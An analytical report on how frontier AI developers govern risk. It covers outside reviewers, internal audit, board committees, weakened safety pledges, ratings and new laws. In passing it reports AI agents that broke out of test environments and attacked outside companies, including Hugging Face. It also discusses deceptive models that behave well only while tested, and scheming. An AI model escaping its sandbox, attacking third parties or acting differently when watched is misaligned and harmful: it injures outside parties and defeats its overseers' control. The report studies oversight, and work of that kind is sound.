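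In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its analysis of risk levels, incidents and practices, but can ask it to redact information in categories defined in advance. User data, legal information and details of model architecture are off limits. People who work alongside the risk team for months could learn how objections are passed along within the company, which no reviewer could learn from a finished report. It is not yet clear whether METR will examine this, since its main expertise is in testing models.

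OpenAI has also said that it will let third parties evaluate its models. In its legal framework, the company says it "may solicit" advice from outside experts but does not commit to doing so. For information security, OpenAI already has ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The company evidently accepts outside auditing where a recognised standard exists, but there is not yet an equally established standard for auditing who may release a frontier model.

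### Enterprise risk management and a central risk function

OpenAI partly follows the enterprise risk management practice that the survey described. It says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, inform its approach. That is weaker than implementing either one, because a company can draw on a standard and still leave out parts of it.

OpenAI's framework also covers only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It addresses severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Anthropic likewise restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with others in separate policies, to keep the document focused. There is a good case for a narrow scope in a safety policy, but enterprise risk management is supposed to connect these risks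 with a company's other risks, for instance when a commercial contract gives a customer early access to a model whose safeguards are unfinished. Anthropic makes one such connection by requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts.

Neither Anthropic's Executive Risk Council nor OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council coordinates risk management across the company, though their names suggest a central risk function. In October 2024 Anthropic included its council, which was to oversee security programs, in an explicitly non-binding list of plans. OpenAI announced its council in December 2025, and Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described it as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners.

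The lack of public evidence is a weaker sign of absence here than for the other structures. A board committee or an outside audit gains much of its value from being visible, but a unit that keeps an internal list of risks could do its job without outsiders knowing about it. Developers may therefore have more such units than they have disclosed.

### What happened in practice

The most candid account of compliance comes from Anthropic itself. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, it reviewed its own record and found four shortfalls, which are still on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy:

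- It completed a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try several times.
- Tests in one domain were not designed to show that the model had a sixfold safety margin, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and the first two do look minor. The third is more worrying, because a test that fails to bring out what a model can do may make a dangerous model look safe.

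Anthropic responded to the findings by concluding that its rules needed more flexibility. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and changed the policy's approach to the safety margin. These changes may have been sensible, but the same company wrote the rule, broke it, investigated the breach and then decided that the rule had been too strict. An internal auditor would have reported the breach to the board, which could have asked whether the rule or the behaviour needed to change.

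Anthropic has promised third-party compliance reviews, but its log, which runs to May 2026, lists no completed review. One may still have taken place, because the policy requires the company to commission a review but not to publish it. An unpublished review can help directors, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the company more.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz reports that METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the methods of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. This is more useful than simple approval because it suggests that METR examined the report's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company reviews models before employees use them. In one section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment of the risk that such models are misaligned. That may catch mistakes, but it can't replace a reviewer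 with no connection to the company.

Other evidence from Anthropic is self-graded. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug bounties. Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress in its yearly Public Benefit Report, and the trust adds closing comments. The roadmap entry is good evidence that people did the work, but neither document comes from an independent auditor.

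During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that another model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which meant stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

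OpenAI has stopped work and delayed a model at considerable cost, applying a threshold that had been theoretical until then. This is evidence of practice that SaferAI's method would not capture, but it is weaker evidence about governance. Business Standard attributes the pause to the company and doesn't name an officer or committee that ordered it. The pause would show that the Safety and Security Committee works if the committee insisted on it against executives' wishes, but the committee's power is still untested if executives made the decision and informed it afterwards.

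Anthropic's agents also attacked real companies during tests. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Internal auditors, who work outside the responsible teams, typically check such explanations before a company releases them.

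At both companies the harm occurred during testing, before any release decision, but most of the structures in the tables above deal with releases. A committee that can delay a launch has no obvious occasion to check whether a test environment is secure, and a risk officer who approves deployments may not see the plan for a test. OpenAI has partly closed this gap by monitoring its most capable models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools, and by running its frontier training without live internet access. Its new safety reviews also begin in the research stage. Of the structures that experts endorsed, internal audit is the best suited to checking whether such controls work, because auditors can examine any part of the company without waiting for a launch.

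## Why are some endorsed practices not adopted, and do ratings or laws change that?

In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that developers should have an internal audit team that reports to the board. Three years later, none of the five developers with the most capable models has documented one. Developers rarely explain such gaps, so outsiders have to infer the reasons, which seem to differ between practices. Internal audit teams may be missing because nobody with power over developers has insisted on them, whereas competition is a large part of Anthropic's explanation for withdrawing its pledge to pause. Ratings have had little visible effect on governance so far. The laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish their governance arrangements rather than adopt particular ones.

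### The obstacles that experts named

At the workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey, the organisers asked attendees what was blocking the creation of best practices. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* lists the answers but not how many attendees gave each one, so an item may reflect one person's view. One attendee distinguished obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to spreading them. Because the discussion covered practices of all kinds, several of the obstacles hardly apply to governance structures. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of how far each obstacle applies to an internal audit team or a board risk committee.

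| Obstacle | Would it stop a developer from setting up either structure? |
|---|---|
| *Working out what best practice is* | |
| No agreed criteria, for example for audits of models | Partly. Auditors lack a standard for model tests, but they can check whether a company follows its own policy. |
| No agreed definitions of terms such as AGI | No |
| The field changes quickly | Partly. Audit methods would go out of date, but a committee would not. |
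| Refining a practice takes time | No. Other industries have already refined these structures. |
| Different views on when AGI will arrive | Partly. The structures may seem premature to people who think AGI is distant. |
| Existing initiatives do not address AGI developers' particular problems | Partly. This applies more to general risk standards than to committees. |
| Uncertainty about AI's effects on the economy and national security | No |
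| *Spreading it* | |
| Developers may give up profit for safety only if their rivals do too | Only if the structure delays launches |
| Developers fear that a less responsible rival will get there first | Only if the structure delays launches |
| Antitrust law may restrict cooperation between developers | No. A developer can set up both structures alone. |
| Plaintiffs could use the risks a developer discloses as evidence | Yes, in the case of auditors' written findings |

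The liability explanation applies most directly to internal audit, because auditors put a company's flaws in writing. If they report that a developer's cyber tests missed an obvious kind of attack, and a customer later uses the model for that attack, the report could help plaintiffs show that the company knew about the gap. Lawyers have a similar motive to keep published frameworks vague. But a company that never looked for the flaw could also face negligence claims, so it is unclear whether auditors would raise or lower its legal risk overall. No developer appears to have given liability as its reason for not having internal auditors.

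### Unwilling, indifferent or silent?

In SaferAI's ratings, the gap between the median score and the peer ceiling is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because mature practices exist but developers do not adopt them.

The gap alone can't show that developers are unwilling to adopt a practice. A company scores zero on internal audit if it rejected the idea, never considered it, or has auditors but didn't mention them.

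Open opposition seems rare. In the 2023 survey, only three of the 25 employees of AI developers disagreed with having an internal audit team, although the employees' answers may not represent the views of the executives whose work the auditors would examine.

Indifference fits the evidence better. Schuett writes that frontier developers have historically wanted to "move fast and break things" and have generally opposed formal processes. He adds that the law did not require them to have internal auditors, and that it was unclear whether investors and business partners expected it. Developers do provide assurance where outsiders expect it. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish security certifications in online trust centres. A business customer can ask for a security certificate before signing a contract, but has no equally standard way to ask whether the supplier's board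 hears about risks from anyone other than the executives.

Part of the gap also exists because developers don't disclose every practice they have adopted. Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk became public through a share filing, not through its safety policy, and similar disclosures could show that other developers have more governance structures than their frameworks suggest. But nondisclosure is a weaker explanation for a company such as OpenAI, whose frameworks describe its governance in detail and would probably mention an internal audit team if it had one.

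### Does internal audit suit AI development?

Another possible explanation is that internal audit suits banks but not companies that build frontier models. Schuett thinks that it suits these companies well, because their tests can mislead the people who rely on them. He describes four weaknesses and what auditors could do about each:

- A developer may never test for some dangerous capabilities. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out which ones other developers run.
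- Results from a laboratory may not hold in the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, to see how far the tests generalise.
- The people who build a model often test it too, and they may play down bad results because they want to launch. Auditors could oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased readings.
- Most tests record only how a model behaves, so a deceptive model might behave well only while somebody is testing it. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception directly.

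He also wants auditors to check whether a developer keeps to its framework. Staff who want to avoid an expensive pause have a reason to judge the safeguards good enough, and may follow the rules only superficially. An auditor could notice this by attending meetings and interviewing staff, but probably not by reading only the final report.

Schuett also proposes a less common role for the auditor, as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of power-seeking could tell the auditor, who is independent of management, without taking sensitive information outside the company. The auditor could then raise the matter with the board.

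Schuett accepts that auditors would cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that repeating the work could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay may also be in the developer's interest. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes hurt Alphabet itself. If a launch is profitable for the developer and dangerous for everyone else, self-interest gives the developer no reason to wait.

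Internal auditors are formally independent, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, so Schuett recommends outside auditors, red teams and ethics boards as a complement. The benefits also depend on the auditors' skill. Few people know both AI and auditing, and internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. They would also have to develop their own methods, since he found no internal audit methodology for frontier AI.

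Gomez and colleagues suggest practical solutions to several of these problems. They think the most flexible arrangement combines the company's own chief audit executive with outside specialists. The executive plans the audits and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, while the specialists bring missing skills and make the findings more credible to outsiders. A developer could start more simply, as the British bank Monzo did. It outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, later combined its own staff with outside auditors, and did most of the work in-house by 2024.

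To limit friction, the proposal would match the timing of audits to how fast things change. Annual audits would suit governance and stable technical systems, while audits every three or six months would suit the riskiest areas after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's capabilities. After an unforeseen event, a narrow review could provide limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Automated checks could monitor some controls continuously. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three releases would fall between annual audits.

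The hardest trade-off concerns access to information. Organisation charts and board minutes show who should make decisions, and written procedures show how controls should work. Interviews and incident records show what staff do in practice. Logs, test results and model weights show how the systems themselves behave, but they could also do the most harm if leaked.

Auditors who see only charts and procedures can confirm that a control exists, but not that it works. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. They suggest protecting the most sensitive material with secure rooms, different levels of access and time limits. OpenAI used limits of this kind when it let Apollo Research examine the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for signs of scheming.

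Poor fit could therefore reasonably explain why developers lack internal audits of models, which require scarce experts and can delay launches. It does not explain why they have no internal audits of governance, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the cheapest and least disruptive kind. They also warn against relying on governance audits alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not fixed a known weakness in its software. A developer could begin with governance audits and add checks of its technical controls later. Nobody appears to have published a study of how any of these designs works at a frontier developer, so the case for them still rests on experience elsewhere.

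### Competition and weaker commitments

If competition is a main obstacle to adopting endorsed practices, we would expect developers to drop promises that could slow them down and keep the rest. The best-documented changes since early 2025 partly fit that pattern.

| Developer and versions | What became weaker | Does it concern governance? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | A commitment to have outside red teams test safeguards became an option to show them unredacted documents | Yes, it concerns outside checks |
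| xAI, February to August 2025 | "Would" became "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became optional | Partly, because it affects incident procedures and information sharing |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Danger thresholds and plans for monitoring released models became less precise | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The company may now justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models | Only indirectly, because it gives decision-makers more discretion |
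| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | An "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | The company withdrew its pledge to pause on its own if it could not keep risks acceptable | No, it concerns the response to a risk, not who decides |

Google DeepMind's older text named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council, so it was already unclear which of them would decide. But outsiders could at least tell from that text which bodies to ask about a decision, which they cannot do from the new one.

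Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Competition could explain them, but so could lawyers wanting fewer binding promises or staff concluding that the old commitments were badly designed. A company can also improve its internal processes while simplifying its public document.

Anthropic did explain its decision. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that clear evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade other companies and governments to act too. In Anthropic's account, three things went wrong:

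- The evidence was not clear. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous.
- Governments gave priority to competitiveness and economic growth, and action on safety was slow.
- Some safeguards for later models may be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described protection of model weights against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

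An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because it might then have had to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. The pledge was weaker than many people believed, because from the policy's second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

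The new policy kept Anthropic's main governance commitments, such as its channel for reporting violations. This is consistent with the idea that competition mainly threatens expensive promises, since a developer that pauses for a long time could lose its place in the market, while a reporting channel costs little.

But by the same reasoning, competition doesn't explain well why developers lack auditors and board committees, which also cost little compared with a pause. They would become expensive only if they stopped a launch. A developer that avoids them for competitive reasons must therefore expect them to stop a launch, or at least delay it.

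Without a firm rule on pausing, the people who make the decision matter more. Under the old policy, an auditor could check whether a model had passed a threshold and whether Anthropic had then done what it promised. Now the auditor would also have to check whether the decision-makers saw the best evidence against a launch and had a good answer to it. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have required board approval to release models above a certain capability level, which would have been a relatively small burden. Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

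GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This does not prove that the others followed Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had already loosened parts of its framework in 2025.

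### Do ratings change what developers do?

Stelling and colleagues expect ratings to improve practice through companies' reputations, especially where a good reputation helps a company hire staff or deal with regulators. Ratings can also show that a practice is feasible. Once one developer has promised an annual external audit, its competitors can't so easily call such audits impractical.

Evidence from other industries offers some support for this. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from an agency that advises socially responsible investors. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The effect was concentrated among companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

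Both conditions suggest that ratings could improve AI governance, since a board risk committee costs little and regulation is growing. But while Chatterji and Toffel could measure improvement by companies' toxic emissions, AI governance has no comparable measure that is independent of the raters. A higher score may therefore mean only that a company has written a better document.

So far, the ratings show no such improvement. SaferAI rated five leading developers' frameworks in July and December 2025, and xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs in between. xAI's governance score fell from 23% to 16%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 16% to 12%. The other three frameworks did not change, but OpenAI's score fell three points, Anthropic's rose one and Meta's stayed the same. Google DeepMind's drop is therefore hardly larger than the ordinary variation in scoring, but xAI's probably reflects weaker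 text in its revised framework. This is a very small test over a short period, and both companies may have begun their revisions before they saw the July ratings.

The Future of Life Institute is more optimistic about its own work. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies now take part, compared with almost none at first. But Tegmark has an interest in the project's success, and taking part in a survey changes what a company discloses rather than how it governs risk.

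The other visible responses are no stronger as evidence that ratings change practice. Meta's later reply to the questionnaire likewise changed only what the company disclosed, and SaferAI influenced G42's framework by helping to write it, not through a published score. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises open models because the businesses that use them choose the safety controls themselves. A company that publicly rejects a standard is unlikely to adopt it because of a bad grade.

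No developer appears to have announced a new governance structure and credited a rating for it. Ratings could still have an effect that outsiders don't see, for instance if a safety team uses a low score to argue for more staff. Researchers could look for this by asking employees which outside criticisms their company discussed before it revised its framework.

There is better evidence that developers influence one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against questions about biological weapons. It also says the policy pushed its own staff to develop stronger filters. These are Anthropic's claims about its own influence, but the dates of the frameworks are public. In its new policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match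 a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The promise covers only safeguards, so Anthropic would not have to match a rival that appointed an internal auditor.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to publicly describe its governance, adopt a particular governance arrangement, or let an auditor check what it does. If the law only requires a public description, a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak system.

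| Rule | Main requirement on governance | Kind of duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assign responsibility for managing severe risks and for giving the board assurance | Have | Applies to companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers internal governance | Publish | Binding, with fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Create and publish a framework | Publish | Binding from January 2027 |
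| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Be audited | Binding from 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Have and be audited | Voluntary |

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to the structures in the 2023 survey but doesn't require any of them by name. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must document who assesses whether their risk management works, as Gomez and colleagues explain, but can decide who that is. They must also supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can examine them even if the public can't.

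California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a risk framework, but it also sets fines for violating that framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The framework must cover models that a developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. According to GovAI, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can break a commitment to an annual internal audit but not a statement that it "may consider" one. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for their legal duties. This may let them keep more ambitious goals in their voluntary policies, but employees and outsiders then have to work out which document applies to a decision.

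Illinois's SB 315 addresses a different weakness, the reliance on developers' descriptions of themselves, by requiring audits. The audits' effect will depend on the standard that auditors apply. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company may pass even though its framework commits it to very little.

The White House accord covers more of the structures that experts endorsed than any law in the table, because it includes both a board committee and an external auditor. But companies are not legally required to follow it.

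Schuett argues that society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation may eventually have to require it. In other industries, the law often states only that a company must have an internal audit function, and regulators set out the details in guidelines, as the European Banking Authority does for banks. The same approach would suit AI, because regulators can usually revise guidelines faster than parliaments can amend laws. It would not guarantee good audits, since a company can comply by appointing a small team that never contradicts management.

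Laws have had a more visible effect than ratings, at least on developers' documents, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate legal frameworks show. The Illinois audits could provide evidence on developers' practices from 2028, if someone publishes the findings.
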